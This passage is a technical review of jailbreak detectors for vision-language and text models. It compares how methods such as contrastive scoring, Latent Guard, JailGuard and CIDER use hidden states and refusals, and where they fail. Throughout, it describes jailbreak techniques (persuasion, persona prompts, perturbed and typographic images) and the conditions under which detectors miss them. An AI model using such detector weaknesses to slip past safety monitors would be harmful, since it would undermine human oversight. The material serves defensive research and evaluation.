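The detector takes the last input token's hidden state at the chosen layer, a vector of about 4,096 numbers, and a small network compresses it to 256. Hua and colleagues trained this network to keep examples from the same dataset close together and those from different datasets apart, and to push the average harmless example away from the average malicious one.

In the compressed space, each training dataset forms a group with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the group spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new input z is from a group, relative to that spread:

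D(z, μ, Σ) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

The score compares the nearest group of each kind:

score = (distance to the nearest harmless group) − (distance to the nearest malicious group)

A high score means the input is closer to known attacks than to known harmless inputs, and the detector flags it if the score exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example with two dimensions instead of 256, a harmless group has mean (0, 0) and standard deviations 1 and 3, while a malicious group has mean (4, 3) and standard deviations 1 and 1. An input at (2, 3) is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24 from the harmless group and 2 from the malicious group, so the score is the difference, 0.24. Ordinary distances would give a score of about 1.6. The score here is lower because much of the input's distance from the harmless mean lies in a direction in which harmless inputs vary a lot.

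As in the repaired JailDAM, the subtraction keeps the detector from flagging an input as malicious just because it is unfamiliar. An unusual X-ray that is 9 units from the nearest harmless group and 11 from the nearest malicious one scores 9 − 11 = −2 and passes.

A second version of the detector replaces the Mahalanobis distance with the distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example and the 50th-nearest malicious one.

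### Does the detector need the protected model's hidden states?

Hua and colleagues compared their detectors with others on the same broad test that they used for the repaired JailDAM. These are the results with LLaVA-1.6-7B as the target:

| Detector | Source of its features | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive scoring, Mahalanobis | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.986 |
| Contrastive scoring, nearest neighbours | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.977 |
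| Repaired JailDAM | CLIP | 0.915 |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA, refusal words | 0.901 |
| Logistic regression | FLAVA | 0.617 |
| K-means clustering | FLAVA | 0.598 |

FLAVA is a general-purpose encoder for text and images, unconnected to the target model. Hua and colleagues included it to test whether detection requires the target's internal states, which may carry signals from its safety alignment. FLAVA scored poorly, so they conclude that those states are essential.

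The comparison doesn't establish that, because the FLAVA detectors in this test used simpler classifiers. The gap of 0.369 between the best of them and the best LLaVA detector therefore reflects a difference in method as well as in features. The gap was much smaller when Hua and colleagues applied the same method to both encoders. In their easier test, with harmless examples from MM-Vet, a Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.994 with LLaVA's hidden states and 0.977 with FLAVA's, and a nearest-neighbour detector reached 0.964 and 0.887. The gap was smaller partly because such an easy test leaves little room for a better encoder to score higher.

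The encoders also differ in many ways unrelated to refusal. FLAVA condenses an input into 768 numbers, whereas LLaVA contains a language model with 7 billion parameters that has learned to follow instructions and answer questions about images, so LLaVA may understand a disguised request better. The repaired JailDAM did slightly better than HiddenDetect, even though JailDAM uses CLIP, which never learned to refuse, while HiddenDetect looks for the target's refusal words.

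The test also doesn't require the hidden states to come from the protected model. An input counts as malicious because of the dataset it belongs to, whichever model receives it. An operator could therefore run LLaVA as a detector in front of another model. The verdict would be the same for every target, so the defence would be model-independent, and the detector would in effect be a guard model built from LLaVA's hidden states. Hua and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. Isolating the effect of alignment would require comparing two versions of the same vision-language model that differ only in whether they had refusal training.

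### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Research on text-only models offers a more direct way to separate the two explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied two versions of Llama and one of Qwen. In a chat model's input, the user's request is followed by a few fixed tokens that open the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the one at the last of these fixed tokens, just before the reply.

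The informative cases are those where the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those of other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those of accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

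An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. They added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". When they shifted its hidden states along the harmfulness direction, it began to answer "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". If the two directions represented the same thing, both shifts should have had the same effect.

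They then built a detector, Latent Guard, from the hidden states at the end of the request. Its score is the average over all layers of

cos(h, mean of harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of harmless requests)

where h is the hidden state of the new request, and a positive score means "harmful". With Qwen2-7B as the target, Latent Guard caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. On jailbreaks that used prompt templates, it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Some persuasive prompts also lowered the harmfulness score itself, so this signal is not immune to jailbreaks.

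### A test across fifteen models

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) re-examined Latent Guard on 15 models, using only text prompts. Harmful requests are usually the ones models refuse, so it is hard to tell whether a score tracks harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, the study used prompts on which two models disagree.

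Call the models A and B, and take only the prompts that one of them refused and the other answered. Let π(A, B) be the probability that the detector built on A gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered. Then

Π = π(A, B) + π(B, A) − 1

If the detector measures something that both models represent in the same way, its scores will be the same on A and B. If 70% of the time those scores favour the prompts that A refused, then the other 30% of the time they must favour the prompts that B refused, and Π is 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each model's scores follow its own refusals instead, the two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.7, which gives Π = 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5.

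For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. The probability that the model's first word begins a refusal, which measures refusal directly, had a Π of about 0.45. These results confirm the division that Zhao and colleagues found and extend it to many more models.

The detector was independent of refusal, but it did not perform well. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests written in slang or given a persuasive justification, and harmless requests containing alarming words. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the target model refused, typically about 4.5%.

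| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.75 | 24% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| The target model's own refusals | – | 32% |

Using hidden states from the end of the request, Latent Guard ranked prompts less accurately than a classifier that only counts words and word pairs. The word counter had 2,000 training examples of each kind and Latent Guard only 100, but giving Latent Guard 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. A linear classifier trained on the same hidden states reached 0.81, about the same as a similar classifier trained on sentence embeddings from a small encoder unrelated to the target. The hidden-state classifier was clearly better only on requests with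 a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. The target's hidden states may therefore contain some information about harm that a general encoder misses, although extracting it took 2,000 labelled examples of each kind.

When applied just before the reply, Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts than the model refused, but its scores followed the model's refusal decision. Part of the gain is also because Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Of 135 sampled replies to harmful prompts that this search counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial answers or refusals in different words.

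These findings are relevant to the image detectors because HiddenDetect and contrastive scoring both use the last token before the reply. At that position, Mishra and colleagues found little connection with refusal in the first 40% of a model's layers, after which the connection rose and was strongest near the end. In LLaVA, HiddenDetect uses layers 16 to 29 of 32, almost all of which are in the range where refusal dominates, as one would expect from a detector that looks for refusal words. Contrastive scoring uses layers 14 to 16, where the connection begins.

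Training matters as well as position. When Mishra and colleagues trained classifiers at the position just before the reply, using 500 or more labelled examples of each kind, the scores lost most of their connection with refusal. Contrastive scoring also learns from about 2,000 labelled examples in total, so it may rely on refusal much less than its position in the network suggests. Testing this would require measuring Π on prompts that include images.

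### Detection in models that don't refuse

If detectors mainly use what a model learned in pretraining, they should work on models without safety alignment. Zhou and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of the pretrained and chat versions of five families of text-only models. After the first few layers, the classifiers distinguished malicious questions from normal ones with over 95% accuracy in both versions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and that alignment connects those concepts to refusals.

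The classifiers could have succeeded simply by detecting differences in writing style. The malicious questions came from three published collections, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so the two sets probably differed in style as well as in harmfulness. Accuracy was already close to 80% after the first layer, where a model has done little more than combine nearby words, and that would be surprisingly early for a concept of ethics to appear.

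In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could reliably tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts in pretrained and instruction-tuned text models, and in a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had removed the refusal behaviour. Patterns learned from the instruction-tuned Llama also carried over to the version without refusals. In that version, Kadali and Papalexakis used the patterns to find and skip the layers that responded most strongly to a jailbreak, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 harmless prompts.

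This is good evidence that detecting a jailbreak doesn't require a disposition to refuse. But most of these jailbreaks assigned the model a persona or told it to ignore its rules, and a detector can recognise that format without judging whether the underlying request is harmful.

Other work on text models supports the same conclusion. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while classifiers could still identify moral content perfectly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores barely changed. This second result isn't decisive, because the refusal signal in the hidden states didn't change much either. The fine-tuning seems to have altered the models' answers without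 removing what they had learned about refusing.

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) found that, in vision-language models, directions that almost perfectly identified harmful combinations of image and text had little control over whether the model refused them. This shows that recognition need not lead to refusal, but because the models had already been through safety training, it doesn't show which stage of training produced the recognition.

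### Is the detector recognising harm or wording?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) present the strongest challenge to all these classifiers in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the hidden states that models computed for text prompts. These were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but did far worse on new datasets. The next table shows the share of harmful requests the classifiers caught in AdvBench, which was not in their training data.

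| Model | Pretrained version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

Alignment made almost no difference, which fits the idea that these classifiers don't depend on it. But they weren't reliably detecting harm in either version. (The figures use a threshold fitted to the training data, so recalibration might have recovered some of the missed requests.)

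To find out what the classifiers had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced only the harmful words in harmful requests, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o rephrased some of the harmless requests, the classifiers accepted 83% to 100% of them. They had evidently learned to associate a certain way of phrasing instructions with harm. They also reacted to individual words and flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

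When Wang and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models whether requests were safe, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests and 99.8% of the harmless ones. ECSO relies on the same ability when it asks the target model to judge its own answer. A hidden-state detector can therefore fail even when the model can identify the request as harmful, because the detector has learned to rely on an easier cue.

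Contrastive scoring has some protection against this problem because Hua and colleagues chose the layer using closely matched pairs of prompts and trained on several datasets that mix text and images. Yet one of the two training aims is to keep datasets apart, which rewards the network for recognising which dataset an example came from. An experiment with multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation gradually becomes harmful, suggests that the detector relies on having seen similar examples. It failed to catch these attacks when its training data contained none, and improved dramatically with 5 to 10 examples. The hidden states must already have contained useful information about the new attacks, but the detector couldn't use it without those examples.

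### Two detectors that don't look for refusal words

Liang and colleagues designed Learning to Detect to recognise attacks without training on any. It builds on their layer-by-layer classifiers, which learn from 100 openly harmful inputs and 100 ordinary ones. Each classifier estimates the probability that an input is unsafe:

pₗ = sigmoid(w · hₗ + b)

The estimates from all sufficiently accurate layers form a profile of the input. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the profiles of 320 safe inputs, and the detector flags a new input if the autoencoder rebuilds its profile poorly.

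In an invented example with four layers, a safe input might have the profile (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and an openly harmful one (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). A jailbreak might produce (0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2), because the attack suppresses the signal in the later layers without erasing it from the earlier ones. The autoencoder has learned only flat, low profiles, so it rebuilds this one badly. Liang and colleagues found that the average profiles of real attacks mostly lay between those of safe and openly harmful inputs.

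The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for all five attacks on each of three vision-language models. One of these attacks was MML, on which HiddenDetect did worse than chance with LLaVA. LLaVA's hidden states evidently separated MML attacks from harmless inputs, but the difference didn't show up as refusal words.

That still doesn't show that the classifiers recognise harm. Their unsafe examples are commands from AdvBench and their safe examples are questions about everyday scenes from GQA, so they could have learned to tell commands from questions. The autoencoder, like the original JailDAM, learns only from safe inputs, so it might flag safe inputs that are unfamiliar. This risk is smaller than in JailDAM because an X-ray would have to produce an unusual pattern of unsafe probabilities, not just look different from the training images. Testing the detector on harmless commands and medical images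 would address both concerns.

In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate classifier on each layer of four vision-language models. Nearly all the classifiers were close to 100% accurate on familiar data, but none of those for Janus-Pro stayed above 80% on every unfamiliar dataset. They suspected that most of a layer's values are irrelevant to jailbreaks and mislead the classifier.

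Their remedy is to find the values that matter, which they call JailNeurons. They take an attack that has succeeded and learn a mask, m, with one number between 0 and 1 for each value in a layer's output. The layer passes on (1 − m) times its normal output, so a 1 switches a value off completely. Training minimises

λ · (sum of the mask) + (loss for answering with a refusal such as "Sorry")

The first term keeps the mask small, and the second rewards masks that turn the harmful answer into a refusal. The values with the largest mask numbers are the JailNeurons. Gan and colleagues collect them from several layers and use them to train an ordinary classifier on labelled attacks and harmless inputs.

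At a false positive rate of at most 5%, a detector trained on the JailBreakV collection caught 94.2% of a new kind of perturbed image with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 85.3% with Janus-Pro. It also caught every FigStep image, which is less surprising because JailBreakV contains similar attacks. The variety of the training data mattered a great deal, since with LLaVA, a detector trained only on FigStep caught 52.4% of the perturbed images.

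JailNeurons fall between the two explanations. The final classifier is trained on labels and doesn't check whether the target model is about to refuse, but the search for neurons assumes there is a refusal to restore. If the model never learned to refuse, training might still make it output the word "Sorry", but the selected neurons could then have little to do with jailbreaks. The classifier might still work, since other classifiers separate prompts in unaligned models, but it would lose the advantage that Gan and colleagues designed the search to provide.

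## Is protection equal across models?

A detector can protect two target models equally in three senses. It can catch the same share of attacks on both, leave both with the same attack success rate, or lower the two rates by the same amount. One kind of equality doesn't guarantee the others. When Xu and colleagues tested CIDER on requests from RedTeam-2k, it caught 81.37% of the attacks, whichever model it protected. It also lowered attack success by about 28 percentage points on both LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. But 1.87% of the attacks still worked on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 15.63% on MiniGPT-4.

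### The 2024 comparison of CIDER and JailGuard

Xu and colleagues' main test paired perturbed images with harmful requests from HarmBench. They ran JailGuard with five target models and CIDER once.

| Detector and target | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| JailGuard with InstructBLIP | 32.25% |
| JailGuard with LLaVA-1.5-7B | 39.50% |
| JailGuard with MiniGPT-4 | 69.50% |
| JailGuard with Qwen-VL | 77.50% |
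| JailGuard with GPT-4V | 94.00% |
| CIDER with any target | 79.69% |

CIDER's detection rate was the same for every target model because the inputs were the same and the detector doesn't depend on the target. The rate would have been just as uniform if CIDER had caught only 20% of the attacks, so uniformity doesn't show that CIDER detects attacks well.

JailGuard's detection rate varied by almost 62 percentage points across models. It beat CIDER on GPT-4V, Xu and colleagues' example of a well-aligned model, and came within about two points of it on Qwen-VL. JailGuard, the model-dependent detector, may therefore flag more attacks than CIDER when the target model refuses reliably.

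The comparison doesn't include JailGuard's false positive rate for each target. Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold to flag about 5% of their clean calibration pairs, whereas JailGuard flagged about 21% of harmless image inputs in its designers' own test. JailGuard's advantage on GPT-4V could therefore come partly from flagging more inputs overall, including harmless ones.

The two detectors may also have been tested on different numbers of attacks. Xu and colleagues describe a set of 800 pairs, but 79.69% of 800 is not a whole number of pairs, even allowing for rounding. The figure matches 510 out of 640, which would mean four images per request. JailGuard's percentages fit 400 or 800 pairs but not 640. The possible mismatch hardly affects the contrast between 32% and 94%, but the two-point gap between CIDER and JailGuard on Qwen-VL is too small to rank them.

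### Equal detection with unequal outcomes

In the same test, CIDER lowered the attack success rate from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. On InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, where fewer attacks had worked without the defence, the rate with CIDER was about 2% and 1%.

The zero on LLaVA is surprising, because CIDER missed about 20% of the attacks. If its misses had nothing to do with which attacks worked, the remaining attack success rate would be

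60% × (1 − 0.797) ≈ 12%

The actual figure was zero, so none of the attacks that CIDER missed worked on LLaVA. The same calculation gives 11.6% for MiniGPT-4, close to the actual figure of 9%.

The RedTeam-2k results show how much the missed attacks can differ between targets. The "expected" column gives the rate that would remain if detection and success were unrelated.

| Target | Before CIDER | After CIDER | Expected | Reduction in points |
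|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 29.87% | 1.87% | 5.6% | 28.00 |
| InstructBLIP | 24.13% | 4.37% | 4.5% | 19.76 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 43.75% | 15.63% | 8.2% | 28.12 |
| Qwen-VL | 10.62% | 2.37% | 2.0% | 8.25 |

CIDER missed 18.63% of these attacks. Missed attacks that succeeded made up 1.87% of all attacks on LLaVA and 15.63% on MiniGPT-4, so about 10% of the missed attacks worked on LLaVA and 84% on MiniGPT-4. Among the attacks that CIDER caught, about 34% would have worked on each model. The difference between the two models came almost entirely from the attacks that CIDER missed.

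One possible reason is that CIDER uses LLaVA-1.5's encoders. If a perturbation barely changes how those encoders represent an image, CIDER may fail to detect it, but LLaVA-1.5 may also be unaffected by it. MiniGPT-4 has a different image encoder and could still be vulnerable. The shared encoder would then help CIDER protect LLaVA-1.5 in particular, even though CIDER's detection results don't depend on the target model.

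Results from Weng and colleagues only partly support this explanation. They tested CIDER on six models with a perturbed image called ADV-64. With CIDER in place, no attacks succeeded on LLaVA-1.5, but 18.1% succeeded on LLaVA-1.6, which has a closely related image encoder. If a similar encoder were enough to make CIDER effective, fewer attacks should have succeeded on LLaVA-1.6.

Another possible explanation is the small number of images. If one image accounts for most of the misses, the result for each model depends on whether that image works on it. CIDER's protection evidently depends heavily on the image. On the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4, it lowered the success rate of ADV-64 from 44% to 30.6%, but that of ADV-inf from 65% to 1.3%.

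When CIDER detects nearly all attacks, the success rates that remain can differ only slightly between models. It detected 93.87% of ImgJP attacks, and the remaining success rates in Xu and colleagues' test ranged from 0% on Qwen-VL to 4% on MiniGPT-4. The reductions were still very unequal, at 57.5 percentage points on LLaVA and 2.5 on InstructBLIP, because only 4% of the attacks had worked on InstructBLIP before CIDER was added. A small reduction can therefore mean either that a detector is weak or that few attacks worked without it.

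Outcomes can also differ because of what happens after a detection, as with JailDAM-D, which leaves the refusal to the target.

### JailGuard often flags attacks that would have failed

Weng and colleagues also measured attack success before and after adding a version of JailGuard that only rotates images and refuses any input it flags. These are the results for ADV-64, where "expected" is again the rate if detection and success were unrelated.

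| Target | Flagged by JailGuard | Success before | After JailGuard | Expected | After CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40% | 51% | 48% | 31% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 76% | 33.5% | 21.5% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 75% | 13% | 5.5% | 3% | 1.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 33% | 47.5% | 22.5% | 32% | 5% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 74.5% | 30.5% | 18.5% | 8% | 16.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 50% | 44% | 43% | 22% | 30.6% |

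On LLaVA-1.5, JailGuard flagged 40% of the attacks but lowered their success rate by only three percentage points, so it must mostly have flagged attacks that LLaVA would have resisted anyway. Similarly, on MiniGPT-4 13B, it flagged half of the attacks but lowered the success rate by one point. On five of the six models, more attacks still succeeded than expected.

One would expect this from a detector that relies on refusals, because it most easily catches the attacks that the target model already resists. JailGuard's detection rate can therefore overstate how much protection it adds.

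The pattern was weaker for ImgJP. More attacks than expected remained on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, about as many as expected on the two MiniGPT-4 models, and far fewer on InstructBLIP. InstructBLIP is an exception in both tests, and neither its detection rate nor its attack success rate explains why.

Attacks succeeded less often with CIDER than with JailGuard on all six models in the table, but the success rate with CIDER still varied widely across models, from 0% to 30.6%. The CIDER percentages are consistent with a sample of 160 requests and the other success rates with 200, so small differences between the columns mean little.

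Xu and colleagues report that JailGuard slightly raised attack success on GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. In their set-up, JailGuard refused flagged inputs and passed the others to the target unchanged, so it could not make a failed attack succeed. The increase probably reflects random variation in the targets' answers, which is another reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

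### Did alignment cause the differences?

Xu and colleagues attribute the variation in JailGuard's detection rate to safety alignment, but they didn't measure alignment separately. They also classify InstructBLIP inconsistently. They cite it as poorly aligned because JailGuard detected few attacks with it, but elsewhere list it among strongly aligned models because few attacks succeeded against it.

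The attack success rate isn't a stable measure of InstructBLIP's alignment. ImgJP attacks succeeded against the model 4% of the time in the CIDER paper and 43% of the time in a later benchmark by Weng and colleagues. Both studies used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. The model's safety training was presumably the same in both, so the gap may come from differences in the attack images or in how the researchers ran the model.

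A better measure is how often a model answers harmful requests without an attack. Weng and colleagues sent each model 200 harmful requests as plain text, then repeated them with a blank image. The last column averages JailGuard's detection rates across their eight attacks.

| Target | Answered harmful text | Answered with a blank image | JailGuard's average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 7% | 4.5% | 79% |
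| InstructBLIP | 17.5% | 10.5% | 49% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 25% | 73.5% | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 27% | 31.5% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 29% | 59% | 36% |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 30% | 60.5% | 66% |

Qwen-VL fits the alignment explanation because it answered the fewest harmful requests and had the highest detection rate. The other five models show no clear pattern. InstructBLIP answered the second-fewest, but JailGuard detected under half of the attacks on it. MiniGPT-4 7B answered the most plain-text requests but had the second-highest detection rate.

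False alarms may explain MiniGPT-4's high detection rate, since a detector that flags most inputs will also catch many attacks. With JailGuard in place, the 7B version's score on MM-Vet fell from 0.227 to 0.044, while LLaVA-1.5's fell only from 0.306 to 0.285. JailGuard probably flagged many harmless questions to MiniGPT-4, perhaps because the model's answers vary a lot even without an attack.

An attack can also fail because the model misunderstands it. Weng and colleagues found that InstructBLIP often just repeated the text in FigStep's typographic images, while MiniGPT-4 mistook the task for a request to generate an image and apologised that it couldn't. Neither response shows that the model recognised harm. A detector that searches for phrases such as "I apologize" might even count the apology as a refusal, so JailGuard could appear to work because the target misunderstood the task.

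A controlled test would compare JailGuard on the same model before and after additional safety training. Weng and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on a safety dataset called VLGuard. The training eliminated successful attacks on both LLaVA models but lowered FigStep's success on Qwen-VL only from 42% to 33%. They tested VLGuard and JailGuard as separate defences, so they don't report whether the training changed JailGuard's detection rate.

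The case for alignment dependence therefore rests mostly on how JailGuard works and its tendency to flag attacks that would have failed. The ranking of models by detection rate is weaker evidence, because it also reflects how well each model understands images and how consistently it answers ordinary questions.

### Do newer detectors work equally well on newer models?

Hua and colleagues compared several detectors on three more recent targets, using the same broad collection of attacks and harmless inputs. These are the AUROC scores, with Mahalanobis distance as the version of contrastive scoring:

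| Detector | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.778 | 0.440 | 0.762 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 0.799 | 0.759 |
| GradSafe | 0.754 | 0.720 | 0.802 |
| Contrastive scoring | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.962 |

Hua and colleagues ran the repaired JailDAM only once and repeated its score of 0.915 for each target, as its design allows.

Contrastive scoring was almost as uniform across models as a model-independent detector, even though it uses the target model's hidden states. Hua and colleagues achieved this by refitting it to each model, which meant selecting new layers, retraining the network that compresses the hidden states, and setting a new threshold. The best layer was 16 in LLaVA, 22 in Qwen and 21 in InternVL. An operator who changed the target model would have to repeat this work.

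Refitting a detector to each model doesn't guarantee equal results across models. Hua and colleagues also chose new layers for HiddenDetect and new parameters for GradSafe, but HiddenDetect's AUROC was still 0.142 lower on InternVL than on LLaVA. Contrastive scoring learns from about 2,000 labelled examples, whereas HiddenDetect uses a dozen examples and a list of refusal words. The larger training set may let contrastive scoring find whatever signal a particular model provides.

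Defences with similar AUROC scores on two models can also have different error rates in use. At the chosen thresholds, contrastive scoring caught 97.2% of attacks on LLaVA and 98.2% on Qwen, but it also flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs on LLaVA and 24.2% on Qwen. These false positive rates varied by about five percentage points between training runs, so random variation may explain part of the difference.

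### Why JailGuard failed on Qwen2.5-VL

JailGuard's AUROC of 0.440 on Qwen is worse than chance. Hua and colleagues looked at individual cases and found three causes:

- Qwen refused some perturbed-image attacks almost every time. Its answers were so similar that JailGuard found little divergence.
- Other attacks worked on every altered copy, so again the answers didn't diverge. In one example, Qwen kept explaining how to infer someone's personality from their face, even after JailGuard had translated and reworded the request.
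- Rotating harmless photographs from VizWiz, a collection of image questions, changed Qwen's answers and produced high divergence.

Qwen was already safe from the attacks involved in the first cause, so the target didn't fail. The detector shouldn't have failed either, because Zhang and colleagues designed JailGuard's refusal rule for such cases. Hua and colleagues don't mention this rule when describing their implementation, and the results suggest that they left it out.

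Without the rule, stronger alignment can make detection worse. In the earlier simple model, where the target refuses each of eight copies with probability r, divergence appears only when some answers are refusals and others aren't, so

detection rate = 1 − (1 − r)⁸ − r⁸

| Chance that the target refuses a copy | With the refusal rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 34% |
| 50% | Over 99% | 99% |
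| 80% | Nearly 100% | 83% |
| 95% | Nearly 100% | 34% |
| 99% | Nearly 100% | 8% |

Without the rule, JailGuard works best on a target that refuses inconsistently and works badly on one that almost always refuses. This could help explain why JailGuard did so well with GPT-4V in 2024 and so badly with Qwen2.5-VL later, if Xu and colleagues' version included the rule. It also means the Qwen score probably underestimates the original method.

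The rule wouldn't solve the other two problems. Hua and colleagues saw one of them on LLaVA too, where FigStep often worked on every copy.

JailGuard's own test used only attacks that had succeeded against the model under test, because Zhang and colleagues consider failed attempts unimportant for security. Xu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues included attacks whether or not they worked on each target, so a low detection rate in their tests may partly reflect missed attacks that would have done no harm.

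### How the choice of inputs changes the ranking

Liang and colleagues tested the same kinds of detector on LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. They ran the comparison twice, taking the harmless questions first from SEED-Bench and then from MM-Vet2. Each score is the AUROC averaged over five attacks.

| Detector | Harmless inputs | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | SEED-Bench | 0.867 | 0.676 | 0.941 |
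| HiddenDetect | MM-Vet2 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| JailGuard | SEED-Bench | 0.729 | 0.526 | 0.737 |
| JailGuard | MM-Vet2 | 0.481 | 0.418 | 0.600 |
| GradSafe | SEED-Bench | 0.730 | 0.953 | 0.755 |
| GradSafe | MM-Vet2 | 0.608 | 0.940 | 0.637 |

HiddenDetect seems to work much better on CogVLM than on Qwen when the harmless questions come from SEED-Bench, but its averages for the three models are almost identical when they come from MM-Vet2. The attacks and targets were the same in both cases, so the apparent inequality came largely from how each model responded to the harmless questions.

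Even where the averages are nearly identical, results for individual attacks differ. For the MML attack, HiddenDetect's AUROC with MM-Vet2 ranged from 0.325 on LLaVA to 0.694 on CogVLM, so an operator worried about that attack wouldn't get equal protection on the two models.

Liang and colleagues' results for GradSafe also conflict with those of Hua and colleagues. GradSafe did much better on Qwen than on LLaVA in Liang and colleagues' test, but slightly worse in Hua and colleagues' test. Its average on LLaVA in the first test was low largely because it scored close to zero on one attack, UMK. JailGuard's performance also depended on the attack when Nian and colleagues tested it with a 13-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was generally below 0.6 but reached about 0.8 on JailBreakV-28K.

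These results do not clearly show that model-dependent detectors generally work better on one target model than another. JailGuard showed the most consistent pattern, doing worse on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA in both studies and with both sets of harmless inputs.

### Why does CIDER get different scores on different targets?

If CIDER doesn't consult the target, its AUROC on a fixed set of inputs should be the same for every model. But Jiang and colleagues, in their evaluation of HiddenDetect, give it three different average scores:

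| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.750 | 0.730 | 0.677 |
| JailGuard | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4V as a judge | 0.752 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
| GradSafe | 0.798 | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| Perplexity | 0.719 | 0.692 | 0.638 |

Their protocol doesn't explain the differences. They say they tested every method on the same dataset with the default settings from its original paper. By default, CIDER uses encoders from LLaVA-1.5 whichever model it is defending, so under these conditions it should have scored the same for every model.

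Two of the four test sets contain only text, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain what CIDER denoised when there was no image. Its scores on these sets also fell from one target to the next. On XSTest, for example, they were 0.652, 0.635 and 0.576.

The other detectors' results suggest that the test itself caused the drop in CIDER's score. CIDER's average fell by 0.073 between LLaVA and Qwen-VL, and the averages of the other methods in the table fell by 0.071 to 0.081. These methods use very different information, including gradients, altered copies and the predictability of the text (perplexity), so changing the target is unlikely to have affected them all so similarly.

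Jiang and colleagues may have filtered the attacks differently for each target, for example by keeping only those that worked. That would change the test set and could lower every detector's score together, but it would contradict their statement that the dataset was the same. Without the individual verdicts, the cause remains unknown, so the three scores are poor evidence that CIDER depends on the target. The table is equally poor evidence about JailGuard, whose scores varied no more than CIDER's.

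CIDER's scores also varied across models in Liang and colleagues' study. For VAJM's perturbed images, its AUROC was 0.349 with LLaVA, 0.844 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.427 with CogVLM. But some variation in that study would be consistent with a model-independent detector. If an attacker optimises separate images against each model, the detector receives different inputs and can catch different shares of them.

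That explanation doesn't work for HADES, because Liang and colleagues used its published dataset directly. With harmless inputs from SEED-Bench, CIDER's AUROC on HADES was 0.598 with LLaVA, 0.740 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.565 with CogVLM. CIDER's average running time also varied, from 0.75 seconds per input with Qwen to 1.38 with CogVLM, although a detector that doesn't use the target model should take about the same time with each one.

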